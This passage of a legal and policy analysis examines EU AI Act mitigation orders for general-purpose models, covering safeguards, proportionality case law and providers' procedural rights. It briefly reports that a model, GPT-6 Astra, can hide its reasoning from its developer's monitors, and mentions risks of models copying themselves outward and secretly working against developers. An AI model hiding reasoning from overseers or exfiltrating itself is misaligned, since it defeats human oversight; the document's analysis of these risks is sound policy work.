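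There is little public evidence on how well such vetting keeps criminals out. It can fail if a criminal steals an approved user's account or works for an approved company. It may also exclude people who need protection. One of OpenAI's criteria is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field, which a large security firm can show more easily than a small hospital. If the Commission ordered tiered access, it should also require published criteria and a way to appeal a rejection.

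Staging works best when the provider learns something between one stage and the next. Anthropic spent several months improving its safeguards before it judged them robust enough for Fable 5's general release. It then staged the release by subject, releasing the model for most subjects but not biology, and says that holding back the whole model would have delayed the release by weeks or months. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after determining that the model's cyber capabilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. But the first customers got access only a few days before the rest, which left little time to detect misuse. An order could avoid this problem by making each stage depend on a test result rather than a date.

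### Monitoring after release

No developer finds every weakness before release, so the Code asks providers to keep looking. They can search forums and known malware for signs of misuse, analyse how people use the model, and pay outsiders to report flaws. The Code also asks them to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe. Providers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

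Monitoring can help even when the filter is imperfect. Take Model M, the invented example from the previous section, whose safeguards let 7.5% of attacks through. An attacker who tries ten times has a 54% chance of at least one success. If the provider detects half of the failed attempts and closes the account each time, the chance falls to about 14%:

0.075 / (0.075 + 0.925 × 0.5) ≈ 0.14

But an attacker with five accounts would be back at about 53%. An order for monitoring is therefore much less effective without identity checks that make new accounts hard to get.

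Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because conversations with a model can contain medical details or trade secrets. The Code suggests logging methods that protect privacy, though these may make misuse harder to recognise. A provider may also have trouble monitoring the model itself. Android Central reports that GPT-6 Astra can hide its reasoning from OpenAI's internal monitors, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on reading that reasoning.

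### Protecting the weights and isolating tests

A thief who steals a model's weights can run it without filters, identity checks or monitoring. Under the Code, each provider names the attackers its security must withstand, including employees and other insiders, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A hostile state could spend far more, so the Commission might order stronger protection for a model that foreign intelligence services would want.

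To meet this goal, the provider should keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt them, limit the number of people with access and run background checks on those people. It should also guard against the model copying itself to outside systems. The Code exempts a model less capable than one anyone can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

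It is hard to measure how well these precautions work. If no theft is known, the protection may be good, nobody may have tried, or a theft may have gone unnoticed. An independent team could test the precautions by trying to steal the weights with the budget named in the provider's security goal, but the result would hold only until the provider changed its systems.

The Code also lists isolation of test environments, and the attack on Hugging Face shows why. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that traces incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "misconfigurations" at Irregular, a company that tests AI models. An order limited to a provider's own laboratories would have missed those misconfigurations, so orders should also cover contractors.

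Better isolation during testing is one of the least burdensome safeguards for the public, because customers don't lose any functions. It makes tests somewhat less realistic, since an agent that can't reach the real internet has to work in a simulation and may detect this. The main obstacle is legal, because much of this testing happens before a model is on the market.

### Models that anyone can download

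A provider can't recall published weights, because anyone can copy the files and run them on their own computers. The Code therefore ends a provider's duty to protect the weights once it has published them. Filters, identity checks and monitoring run on the provider's servers, so they don't come with the download. The download does include refusal training, but users can remove it with a little retraining.

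Besides ending the download, the Commission could order the provider to ask websites that host copies to remove them. Determined criminals would find the file elsewhere, but casual users might not bother. The Commission could also order the provider not to release more capable versions for download. The company behind ESM3 published the smallest version and offers the two larger ones only through its own interface, with safety filtering. How much this helps depends on how much more the larger versions can do. Qureshi and colleagues expect them to be better at harder tasks but write that the core functions are the same at every size.

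Before a model's weights are published, the Commission could require the provider to run the kind of retraining attack that *Deep Ignorance* used and show that outsiders couldn't easily restore a dangerous ability this way. If the weights are already public, the most useful order may be one that helps potential victims. For instance, the provider of a model that is good at hacking could run it on widely used European software and report the flaws to the software's makers before criminals find them. This would fit the Code's category of tools that help others reduce the risk.

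### Checking that a provider has complied

Some safeguards are visible from outside, but others require access to the company's systems.

| Safeguard | What the Commission could do | Why the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Send dangerous and harmless requests to the public product | The provider may recognise the test accounts |
| Refusal training | Repeat the requests with the filters off | Different wording may give a different result |
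| Data filtering | Inspect samples of the data and try to retrain the model | A longer retraining might succeed |
| Tiered access | Submit test applications and review past approvals | Neither check reveals stolen accounts |
| Monitoring | Stage suspicious activity and time the response | The provider may be unusually alert during an inspection |
| Weight protection | Hire a team to attempt a theft | Staff and systems change |
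| Isolation | Try to reach an outside computer from inside a test | The model may find a route that inspectors missed |
| Staged release | Compare the dates with lists of users | The provider may have learned nothing between stages |

Under the Code, providers must test whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them and whether they are likely to weaken. In most cases, independent evaluators must also examine the model.

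OpenAI showed in November 2026 that a company can give outsiders the access needed to check its internal safeguards. According to ITPro, it agreed to let four organisations see material such as unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will examine whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

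The arrangement is a useful precedent for giving evaluators access, but a weaker one for their independence. OpenAI made the agreements itself, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord, and the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. Under a mitigation order, the evaluators should report to the Commission. Writing their access and a reporting schedule into the order would help the Commission check whether the provider has obeyed without opening a new evaluation.

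### Naming a technique or setting a result

Suppose the Commission has found that ordinary customers can use Model M to break into company networks. It could name the safeguard it wants:

> Within 30 days, the provider shall run a classifier on every exchange with Model M in the Union. The classifier shall assess each answer together with the request and block any answer that would help the user break into a computer network without permission. The provider may exempt customers whose identity and defensive purpose it has verified.

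Or it could set a target and leave the method to the provider:

> Within 90 days, the provider shall reduce the success rate of attacks using Model M to below 1%, as measured by the Commission's network test. The provider passes if at most 4 of 1,000 attempts succeed with all its safeguards on. Each month, it shall report the share of verified security professionals' requests that it blocks. The Commission shall review the limit after six months.

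The first order is quick to carry out and easy to check, since the classifier is either running or not. But the provider could obey it with a classifier so lenient that it stops almost nothing. Attackers could also switch to a method that the classifier doesn't recognise, and the provider would still have complied.

A technique named in an order can quickly become outdated, as Anthropic's classifiers illustrate. If the Commission had ordered separate classifiers for requests and answers in early 2025, it would have chosen the best published design. By January 2026 the company had a design that needed a small fraction of the computing power and was probably safer, but a provider bound by the order would have needed permission to use it. A clause allowing any method that the provider has shown to be at least as effective would solve most of this problem. The Code similarly supports alternatives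 that achieve equal or better results more efficiently.

The second order avoids both problems but depends on the quality of the test. A provider could train its safeguards to recognise the Commission's simulated network while its model remained vulnerable everywhere else, so the Commission would have to keep part of the test secret and change it regularly. Running 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy.

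Chance would also affect which models pass. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1%, the limit, would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would almost always pass. But a model with a rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail 56% of the time. The provider would therefore have to aim well below the limit, and the Commission should allow a second test before it considers a fine. A limit of zero would be worse still, since it is probably impossible, Anthropic thinks, to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

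A company could pass most easily by blocking every question about computer security, much as Anthropic first did with biology. The monthly report would show this but not prevent it. A power to order "mitigation measures" probably doesn't let the Commission order a company to answer more questions, so the Commission would have to revise the limit instead.

The test also counts every success equally, although some matter far more. Anthropic has proposed rating a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it requires and how easily others could discover it. The Commission could use these criteria to decide which successes count. However, Anthropic presented the framework as a draft for discussion. It is also developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the Commission would be judging these providers by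 a standard they had helped to write.

An order on filters should usually specify a result, because the Commission can measure how often attacks succeed. An order to protect weights has to specify precautions, because the Commission can't wait for thefts and count them. The Code's security measures combine the two approaches by pairing each objective, such as preventing unauthorised copying of the weights, with a technique for achieving it. A provider can use another technique if it achieves the same objective and justifies the change. An order written this way would make clear exactly what would satisfy the Commission without requiring a particular technique, provided it also specified who must prove that the alternative works and by what test.

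## When is a mitigation order proportionate?

A mitigation order is proportionate if it would reduce the risk, if no milder measure would reduce it as much, and if its drawbacks aren't excessive relative to what it achieves. The Commission can act before scientists agree on how large the danger is, but it has to reconsider the measure as the evidence develops. For the invented Model M, better filters and identity checks would probably pass this test. Suspending all the model's cyber functions would be defensible for a month but hard to justify for a year.

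### The legal test

The European Commission's text of Article 93 allows a measure only "where necessary and appropriate". Even without those words, an order would have to be proportionate, because Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union applies that requirement to everything the EU does. Under that provision, which the legal scholar Rosanò quotes, the "content and form" of EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary" to achieve the Treaties' objectives. Because this limit covers the form of an action, the Commission will find it hard to explain why it needs an order if a provider offers a commitment that would work equally well.

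A provider can invoke Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52(1), any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary and proportionate, and serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. A provider that has to change or even withdraw one model can still sell others, so the dispute would probably be about proportionality rather than the essence of the right.

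The standard test comes from the European Court of Justice's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), better known as *Fedesa*. The EU had banned farmers from giving five hormones to livestock, and a group of drug companies and others challenged the ban. The Court's test has four steps:

1. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim.
2. It must be appropriate, meaning that it can help to achieve the aim.
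3. It must be necessary. If several appropriate measures are available, the authority must choose the least onerous.
4. Its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

The Court rejected all the challengers' arguments. They said that the authorities couldn't enforce the ban and that it would create a dangerous black market. The Court replied that other methods of control were available and that a partial ban might not prevent a black market either. The challengers also said that information and advice would have been enough to reassure consumers, but the Court accepted that labelling wouldn't achieve the EU's aims, which included removing barriers to trade as well as protecting health. Finally, they said that traders' losses were excessive, and the Court replied that the aims were important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders".

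The proportionality test applies to financial burdens as well as bans, as the Court showed in a case about a levy on cereals (C-8/89, reproduced on the legal database BAILII). An order to pay for a better filter is closer to that case than to *Fedesa*.

### Acting before the science is settled

Under the precautionary principle, EU institutions can act while the existence or size of a risk is still uncertain. They could therefore rely on this principle if Model M's provider argued that the burden of an order was unjustified because nobody had yet used the model to attack a real network.

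The leading case is about a 1998 ban on four antibiotics in animal feed, including virginiamycin, which farmers used to make animals grow faster. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, imposed the ban because it feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass that resistance to people, so that related medicines would stop working. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition partly supported Pfizer's position. It had found no immediate danger to public health in Denmark and had asked for quantitative evidence before a full risk assessment.

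Researchers had found resistant bacteria on raw chickens and in a Dutch farmer's gut, but couldn't prove that the bacteria came from animals treated with the drug. An expert for the Council explained that nobody could observe the transfer of resistance outside a laboratory, because "you can't catch two bacteria in the act". When the judges asked Pfizer what proof it would accept, the company said it would accept the first infection, colonisation or transfer to a human.

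In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court (then the Court of First Instance, now the General Court) rejected that standard. It reasoned that a principle intended to prevent harm would have no purpose if authorities had to wait for the harm. A provider that demands to see the first real attack with Model M would be making Pfizer's argument. Harm would be similarly difficult to prove, since a hospital that finds intruders in its network may never learn which model they used.

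Even when an authority relies on the precautionary principle, the court rules out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (quoted in Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). The authority must first have experts assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. Their advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. If there is not enough time for a full assessment, the authority must use the best data it can get.

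An authority may depart from its experts' advice, but it must give reasons of at least the same scientific level. So if the AI Act's scientific panel advised that Model M was safe, the Commission could still order safeguards, but it would have to answer the panel's reasoning, not just express more caution.

An authority also may not aim for "zero risk". *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (Times Higher Education, 2002), which reprints the court's press release, reports that the Council had left four other antibiotics on the market. In the companion case, *Alpharma v Council* (available on the database Lexploria), the court counted this in the Council's favour because it showed that the Council had targeted the drugs with the highest risk. Little research existed on Alpharma's own product, and the court let the Council rely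 mostly on studies of similar antibiotics. Article 93 gives the Commission less freedom than the Council had, because it requires an evaluation of the model in question.

The European Court of Justice went further in *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010). Some countries suspected that fenarimol, a fungicide, disrupted hormones. Britain had assessed it for the EU and found the risk acceptable, and the Commission first proposed to approve it for ten years. After several member states objected, the Commission approved it for only 18 months and only for crops such as tomatoes, melons and aubergines. The producer lost its main markets, including grapes, apples and pears, and argued that the restrictions amounted to a ban. The Court upheld them because international test methods for hormone disruption were still unfinished, the approval was renewable, and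 the Commission could add other crops after assessing them.

Critics think the courts were too lenient in both cases. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* criticizes the Court in *Gowan* for not checking whether the Commission had done its analysis properly. *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court of First Instance* argues that the court in *Pfizer* set strict requirements for risk assessment and then applied them loosely.

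The Commission shouldn't count on the same leniency for a mitigation order. Fenarimol needed approval before anyone could sell it, so its producer had to show that it met the conditions. AI models don't need such approval. Under Article 93 the Commission has to substantiate its concern, and the precautionary principle can't lower that threshold.

It is also somewhat unclear which dangers the precautionary principle covers. The Treaties mention it for the environment, and the courts extended it to human health. It therefore applies more clearly to a model that could help someone make a virus or shut down a hospital than to one that could empty companies' bank accounts. The legal scholar Ferri thinks precaution has become a general principle of EU law, though he finds parts of its structure unclear.

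### Three possible orders for Model M

Suppose the Commission's concern about Model M is now serious and substantiated. Criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to attack European organisations with it. At present 7.5% of these attempts succeed, and each success causes €2 million of harm, so the 75 successes cause €150 million of harm a year. The Commission is considering three orders. Order A requires better classifiers and identity checks, which take 30 days to introduce. Order B suspends the model's cyber functions and takes effect immediately. Order C withdraws the model.

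| Order | Success rate | Successes a year | Harm | Cost of the order | Harm plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 75 | €150m | €0 | €150m |
| A: classifiers and identity checks | 2% | 20 | €40m | €20m | €60m |
| B: suspension of cyber functions | 0.5% | 5 | €10m | €100m | €110m |
| C: withdrawal | 0% | 0 | €0 | Value of everything the model does | Unknown |

These figures describe a full year with the safeguards working. The costs include what customers lose as well as what the provider pays.

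Order A prevents 55 successes, worth €110 million, for €20 million. Order B prevents 15 more, worth €30 million, but costs €80 million more than A. It is worth the extra money only if the average success causes more harm than

€80 million / 15 ≈ €5.3 million

Order C prevents only five more successful attacks than B, so to be proportionate it would have to cost less than €10 million more than B. But C would also take the model away from people who use it to translate contracts or write software. Even on the generous assumption that withdrawal stops every attack, C is very hard to defend here.

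Order B looks better as a stopgap. During the 30 days it takes to introduce A, criminals would make about 82 attempts, of which six would succeed. Suspending the cyber functions for those days would prevent almost all of them:

82 × (7.5% − 0.5%) ≈ 5.8 successes, worth about €11.5 million

If B's cost builds up evenly over the year, 30 days of it cost about €8.2 million, so B for a month followed by A beats A alone by about €3 million. This margin is small and would disappear if many customers left during the suspension and never returned. But the combination also gives the provider a reason to finish the new safeguards early, because each day of suspension costs it and its customers about €270,000.

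### How much depends on the 7.5%

The 7.5% success rate comes from three successes in 40 test runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 20.4%. Suppose that order A reduces the rate by 73% and order B by 93%, whatever the true rate is.

| True success rate now | Successes a year without an order | Harm that A prevents (cost: €20m) | Further harm that B prevents (extra cost: €80m) |
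|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 16 | €23m | €6m |
| 7.5% | 75 | €110m | €30m |
| 20.4% | 204 | €299m | €82m |

Order A is worth its cost across the whole range, though only just at the bottom, so the provider would gain little by challenging the 7.5% figure if the Commission chose A. The same challenge would damage the Commission's case if it chose Order B for a full year, because B is worth its cost only at the very top of the range.

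With 400 runs and the same share of successes, the range would narrow to about 5% to 11%. Order B would then prevent between €20 million and €44 million of further harm, much less than its extra cost. The extra runs would be cheap, so the Commission could hardly impose an €80 million burden without doing them first.

More runs wouldn't improve the estimates of how often criminals try or how much harm each success causes. The Commission would have to base those on police records, insurance claims and the provider's own logs, all of which miss attacks that nobody noticed. The estimate of average harm could also be too low if it leaves out rare disasters. If one success in 1,000 shut down a power grid and caused €5 billion of harm, the average would rise from €2 million to about €7 million, and B would be worth its cost after all. Such a disaster would happen about once in 50 years under A and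 once in 200 years under B. Tests on a simulated company network can't show whether the right figure is one success in 1,000 or one in a million.

### Why courts don't decide by such sums alone

EU law leaves it to the public authority to decide how much risk society should accept, and courts usually intervene only if its choice is manifestly inappropriate. If courts simply compared costs and benefits, A would win in most versions of this example. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the precautionary principle as an inner limit to the authority's broad discretion. The Commission could reasonably decide that 20 successful attacks a year are too many, even if preventing the last 15 costs more than the damage they do.

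That decision largely determines the outcome of the necessity step. Feshti and Golemi explain that this step looks for the least restrictive measure only among those that are equally suitable for the aim. If the Commission wants a success rate of 2% or less, A is enough and B is unnecessary. If it wants 0.5%, A doesn't achieve the aim, so it isn't a milder alternative. The Commission could therefore make almost any order look necessary by choosing its target after comparing the orders. It should set the target first and explain why it chose that level.

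A provider that thinks the target is too strict has to rely on the fourth step, which weighs the order's disadvantages against its aim. The case law is weakest on this step. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality* reports that since the 1990s critics have accused the Court of Justice of neglecting it and protecting individual rights too little. In *Fedesa*, for example, the Court dealt with heavy losses in a single sentence.

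Money is also a poor measure of some harms. In *Pfizer*, the court treated resistance to antibiotics as virtually irreversible, and Segnana notes that the court allowed the EU to protect medicines that doctors rarely used at the time. A death after an attack on a hospital is also irreversible, but valuing each successful attack at €2 million would make that death look equivalent to a company's lost sales. The totals also don't show who bears the costs and the harm. Under Order A, the provider and its customers bear €20 million of costs. Without it, organisations that may never have used Model M bear €150 million of harm.

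The Commission should still estimate what an order would cost. In *Gowan*, the European Court of Justice wrote that an institution must examine all the relevant facts "carefully and impartially", and the cost of an order is surely one of them. French law is more explicit. *Application of the precautionary principle* (Soulier, 2010) reports that France's highest administrative court won't allow authorities to withdraw or suspend a medicine's authorisation as a precaution without considering the economic consequences. That ruling doesn't bind the EU courts, but an order that never mentioned its cost would be easy to challenge in any court.

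### What the provider would dispute

**Safeguards already in place.** The 7.5% was measured with Model M's filters on, so it already reflects them. It may not reflect account suspensions, and the provider may have improved its filters since the test. If the provider has brought the rate down to 3% on its own, Order A would prevent only ten more successes, a benefit of €20 million, which equals the order's cost. The Commission should therefore repeat the test shortly before it decides. An order to keep an existing safeguard is easier to justify, because it costs the provider little and stops it from dropping the safeguard when a competitor does.

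Some of the criminals whom order A stops would switch to a rival model with equal capability. If half of them did and succeeded there, A would still prevent €55 million of harm for €20 million. It would be worth its cost unless more than about 80% switched and succeeded. Switching would weaken the case for order B more, since if half switched and succeeded, the average successful crime would have to cause almost €11 million of harm to justify the order. The provider's argument that criminals would switch resembles the argument about a black market in hormones that failed in *Fedesa*, so a court probably wouldn't reject a safeguard just because criminals could use another model.

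The provider has a better argument if the Commission knows of an equally dangerous rival model and takes no action against it. *Gowan* requires precautionary restrictions to be "non-discriminatory and objective". The Commission could still start with the model that has the most users or the weakest safeguards, as long as it gave that reason and had a plan to examine the others.

Order B also takes Model M's cyber functions away from the people who defend networks. B prevents 15 more successful attacks than A. If defenders would have used Model M to prevent more than 15 attacks of the same size, B would leave Europe less safe than A would, even before counting its other burdens. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many attacks defenders prevent with such models. The Commission could avoid much of the problem by exempting verified defenders from the suspension. If the vetting works,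 this version of B is less onerous and almost as effective, and the Commission would have to prefer it under the necessity step.

**Effects outside the EU.** Criminals can attack a European hospital from anywhere. Suppose 60% of the attempts on European targets come from users outside the EU, and the provider changes only its European service. Order A would then prevent 22 successes instead of 55, still worth €44 million. Order C would do much worse than in the table. It would leave 45 successes a year, more than twice as many as Order A would leave if the provider applied it worldwide, and European defenders would lose the model altogether.

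This gives the Commission a reason to prefer safeguards that a provider is likely to adopt everywhere. One version of a classifier is cheaper to maintain than two, so the provider might voluntarily extend A to all its customers. It would be much less likely to suspend cyber functions in America because of a European order. If it did, it would probably count the lost American sales as a cost of the order. The Commission could fairly reply that the provider had chosen to accept that loss, unless offering a separate European version was impractical.

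### How long should an order last?

Article 93 doesn't limit the duration of an order or require a review date, but the case law gives the Commission good reason to set a time limit and a review date. The ban in *Pfizer* was an "interim protective measure" that the EU could reconsider after further research. In *Gowan*, the Court held that the restrictions didn't go too far, partly because the approval could be renewed when its 18 months ran out. The approval also required companies to report every year on any health problems among people who worked with fenarimol, and to supply new studies within two years of the international test methods being ready.

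An order for Model M could follow the same pattern. Order B should end automatically when the new classifiers pass an agreed test, or on a fixed date at the latest, so that a dispute over the test can't prolong the suspension indefinitely. Order A could have a first review after six months, like the sample order with a 1% target. If the provider's monthly reports also covered the attacks it detected, that data would replace some of the guesses in the calculation. The Commission should also agree to an earlier review if the provider finds a cheaper safeguard that works as well, or if a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model and the order no longer achieves much.

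A review date protects a company only if the authority is willing to change its mind. The EU never lifted its supposedly interim ban on virginiamycin, and from 2006 it banned all antibiotics as growth promoters. To keep interim orders from becoming permanent by default, the Commission could have them expire unless it adopts a new decision with current test results.

The Commission would also need new evidence to make the order stricter. In *Artegodan*, it had withdrawn several appetite suppressants based on the same scientific data it had used to reach a different decision four years earlier. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00, T-76/00*, the lower court annulled the withdrawals, noting that the assessment of acceptable risk hadn't changed either. The Court of Justice later upheld that result only because the Commission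 had lacked the power to act, so the lower court's reasoning about evidence carries less weight. That reasoning would still help the provider of Model M if the Commission accepted Order A as sufficient and then demanded Order C with no new tests or attacks.

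## What can a provider say or offer before an order is made?

Before the Commission makes a mitigation order, the provider normally has at least ten working days to respond. It can dispute the evidence or argue for a milder safeguard. If the AI Office has opened a structured dialogue, the provider can also offer safeguards, which the Commission may make binding instead of issuing an order. A provider facing a fine gets more time and much clearer rights to see the evidence, even though changing a model can cost more than a fine.

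### The right to be heard

A provider's right to be heard comes from Article 94, since Article 93 doesn't mention a hearing. Article 94 applies Article 18 of an older law on product checks to providers of general-purpose models, with the necessary changes. Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describes this as a safeguard "where needed" beyond the Act's own procedural rights.

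Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires an authority to give a company at least ten working days to be heard before issuing any "measure, decision or order". The authority must state the exact grounds for it, send it to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it.

A mitigation order should count as a "measure", because Article 93 uses the same word. To state its exact grounds, an order for the invented Model M would have to identify the tests behind the "serious and substantiated concern", not just repeat that phrase, and explain why those tests justify requiring better filters.

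The authority may skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission could rarely use this exception for a mitigation order, since it must complete an evaluation first. If the evaluation took three months, the Commission would struggle to explain why it couldn't wait another two weeks to hear the company, unless it had just discovered that criminals were already using the model.

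Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives the provider the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect it adversely. The provider also has a right to see its file, and the institution must give reasons for its decision. In *Commission v Lisrestal* (1996), the Court of Justice held that companies about to lose EU training subsidies should have had a hearing even though the subsidy rules didn't provide for one. The Commission therefore couldn't avoid a hearing by arguing that a "request" falls outside Article 18.

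### Better protection against fines

The Implementing Regulation has a chapter of procedural safeguards, but they apply only after the Commission has sent the provider its preliminary findings, which set out the provisional case for a fine.

| Right | Before a mitigation order | Before a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to respond | 10 working days, except in urgent cases | 21 days |
| Length of the response | No set limit | 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence |
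| Access to the file | A general right under the Charter | Detailed rules, after the preliminary findings |
| Oral hearing | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A provider has only about a week less to respond to a draft order than to preliminary findings. If the Commission sent a draft order on Monday 11 January 2027, the provider would have until at least 25 January to respond. For preliminary findings sent the same day, it would have until 1 February. The 50-page limit isn't very restrictive either, because at the permitted 4,700 characters per page it allows about 39,000 words.

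Access to the file makes a bigger difference. In a fining case, the European Commission must give the provider every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally see the whole file without redactions. They must keep its contents secret, even from the provider, and must report any job they take with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

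Providers still cannot access some material, including internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. The Commission may also withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, or use redacted versions to avoid disproportionate delay.

A provider facing only a mitigation order can't rely on these detailed rules. The Commission may request measures before it opens a fining case, so a provider might get an order without receiving preliminary findings. The provider can still ask to see the file under the Charter, but would have to negotiate over who sees what and when.

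The Commission had little choice but to leave this gap, because the AI Act doesn't authorise it to adopt implementing rules on mitigation orders. Lawmakers could close the gap by amending the Act, or the Commission could voluntarily follow the same procedure for orders.

A provider can ask for more time to answer a draft order, because Article 13 of the Implementing Regulation covers any deadline the Commission sets under the AI Act. The provider must give reasons and apply before the deadline expires. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

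Under these rules, a provider that obeys an order may never see the full file. If it refuses, it gets its best procedural rights when the Commission tries to fine it, but by then it may be too late to challenge the order itself in court.

### Showing the provider the evidence

Ten working days could be enough for the provider to rerun the Commission's tests on Model M, but only if it knew exactly what the tests were. The Commission may, however, want to keep some details secret so that the provider can't train the model to pass.

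The rules for fining cases offer a way around this. Outside experts hired by the provider could examine the tests and the records of each successful attack without passing them on. They might find, for example, that all three successful attacks on Model M used an outdated filter. However, they would know the model less well than the engineers who built it. The Commission could let those engineers see the records too once it had replaced the tests.

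Good records also matter to the Commission. The Actuarial Association of Europe warned in its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) that switching off a provider's logs during an evaluation could make it harder to show what the evaluators did. This could weaken a later measure against the provider. Actuaries use AI models in insurance and pensions, so they have an interest in both rigorous evaluations and reliable evidence.

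### How the rules changed in 2026

The Commission consulted the public on a draft of the Implementing Regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. For providers facing a fine, this minimum would normally have equalled the ten working days that Article 18 guarantees before a mitigation order.

CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer and internet companies, wanted providers to have at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The final text gives them 21 days, halfway between the draft's 14 days and four weeks. CCIA Europe also asked the Commission to waive the 50-page limit where a provider had good reasons, but the final text contains no waiver.

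BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for oral hearings and an independent official to settle procedural disputes. Both exist in EU competition cases. BSA argued that written submissions alone may not be enough in disputes about how a model works or how a company trained it. This concern is reasonable because a conversation between the provider's engineers and the Commission's experts could quickly expose a badly designed test. The final rules don't guarantee a hearing or an independent official, although they don't stop the Commission from meeting a provider.

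The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, mostly wanted stronger powers and more openness. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) asked for experts to declare their interests and for the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations. It also asked that outside researchers and civil-society groups be able to submit evidence, and that the Commission keep complainants' names confidential. Otherwise, a company that builds products on someone else's model could face higher prices or lose access after complaining.

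Uuk and the industry groups disagreed most clearly about logs. Uuk supported switching them off during an evaluation. CCIA Europe replied that this conflicts with the provider's duty to protect the model against cyberattacks, and proposed a controlled test environment that keeps its logs. BSA suggested that both sides agree on a logging protocol. The Commission kept its power to have logs switched off but dropped the words "and remove".

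| Issue | Draft | Final text | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | CCIA Europe |
| Objections to an appointed expert | No formal procedure | Provider may submit reasoned observations | CCIA Europe |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required | Uuk |
| Scope of access to a model | No explicit link to the evaluation's purpose | Must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives | BSA and the Actuarial Association of Europe |
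| Reopening a closed fining case | Possible "at any time" | Those words removed, but still no time limit | CCIA Europe and the Actuarial Association of Europe |

The last change is mostly cosmetic. The Actuarial Association of Europe had objected that the Commission could reopen a case because the systemic risks had changed, even if the provider had done nothing new. The final text still allows this.

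CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the power to order interim measures, or at least add the hearing rights of Article 18. Uuk wanted the power to remain available after a fining case had begun. The Commission accepted neither proposal, keeping the power but limiting it to the period before a case opens.

### Offering a safeguard instead

A provider can't insist on a structured dialogue, because only the AI Office can start one. BSA wanted a dialogue to be required before the Commission demanded access to a model, since the provider's own tests might already answer the Office's questions, but the final rules don't require one.

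Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows an early dialogue about the provider's internal tests and safeguards, and Article 93 allows a later one about the measure the European Commission is considering. Providers have good reason to use the first dialogue to explain what they have already done, because evidence that a safeguard works may affect how the evaluators test the model.

Article 93(3) covers only commitments that the provider of a systemic-risk model offers "during the structured dialogue". If the provider makes the same offer in its written response to a draft order, the Commission could decide that no order is necessary but, on a literal reading, couldn't make the offer binding. The AI Office should therefore open a dialogue whenever a provider makes a serious offer.

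The main benefit for the provider is that it can design the safeguard itself. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can declare that there are "no further grounds for action". In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation through commitments without a formal finding that it broke the law. He thinks that early dialogues could bring real improvements without years of litigation, but that vague promises would suggest the AI Office was avoiding confrontation.

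The declaration may not protect the provider from a fine for past conduct. According to the European Commission's text of Article 101, the Commission must take commitments into account when it sets a fine, which implies that a fine remains possible. A provider should therefore ask the Commission to specify in the decision which matters it closes. The invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year limitation period for a fine, whether or not the provider accepts.

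In return, the provider becomes legally bound to maintain a safeguard that was voluntary. Article 93(3) doesn't set an expiry date, so the provider should propose one and a right to switch to an equally effective method.

Commitments may also harm customers. In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and give outsiders at least a month to comment, but the AI Act has no such requirement. Model M's provider could therefore promise to suspend the model's cyber functions without the security firms that depend on them having any say.

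### What if the provider breaks its promise?

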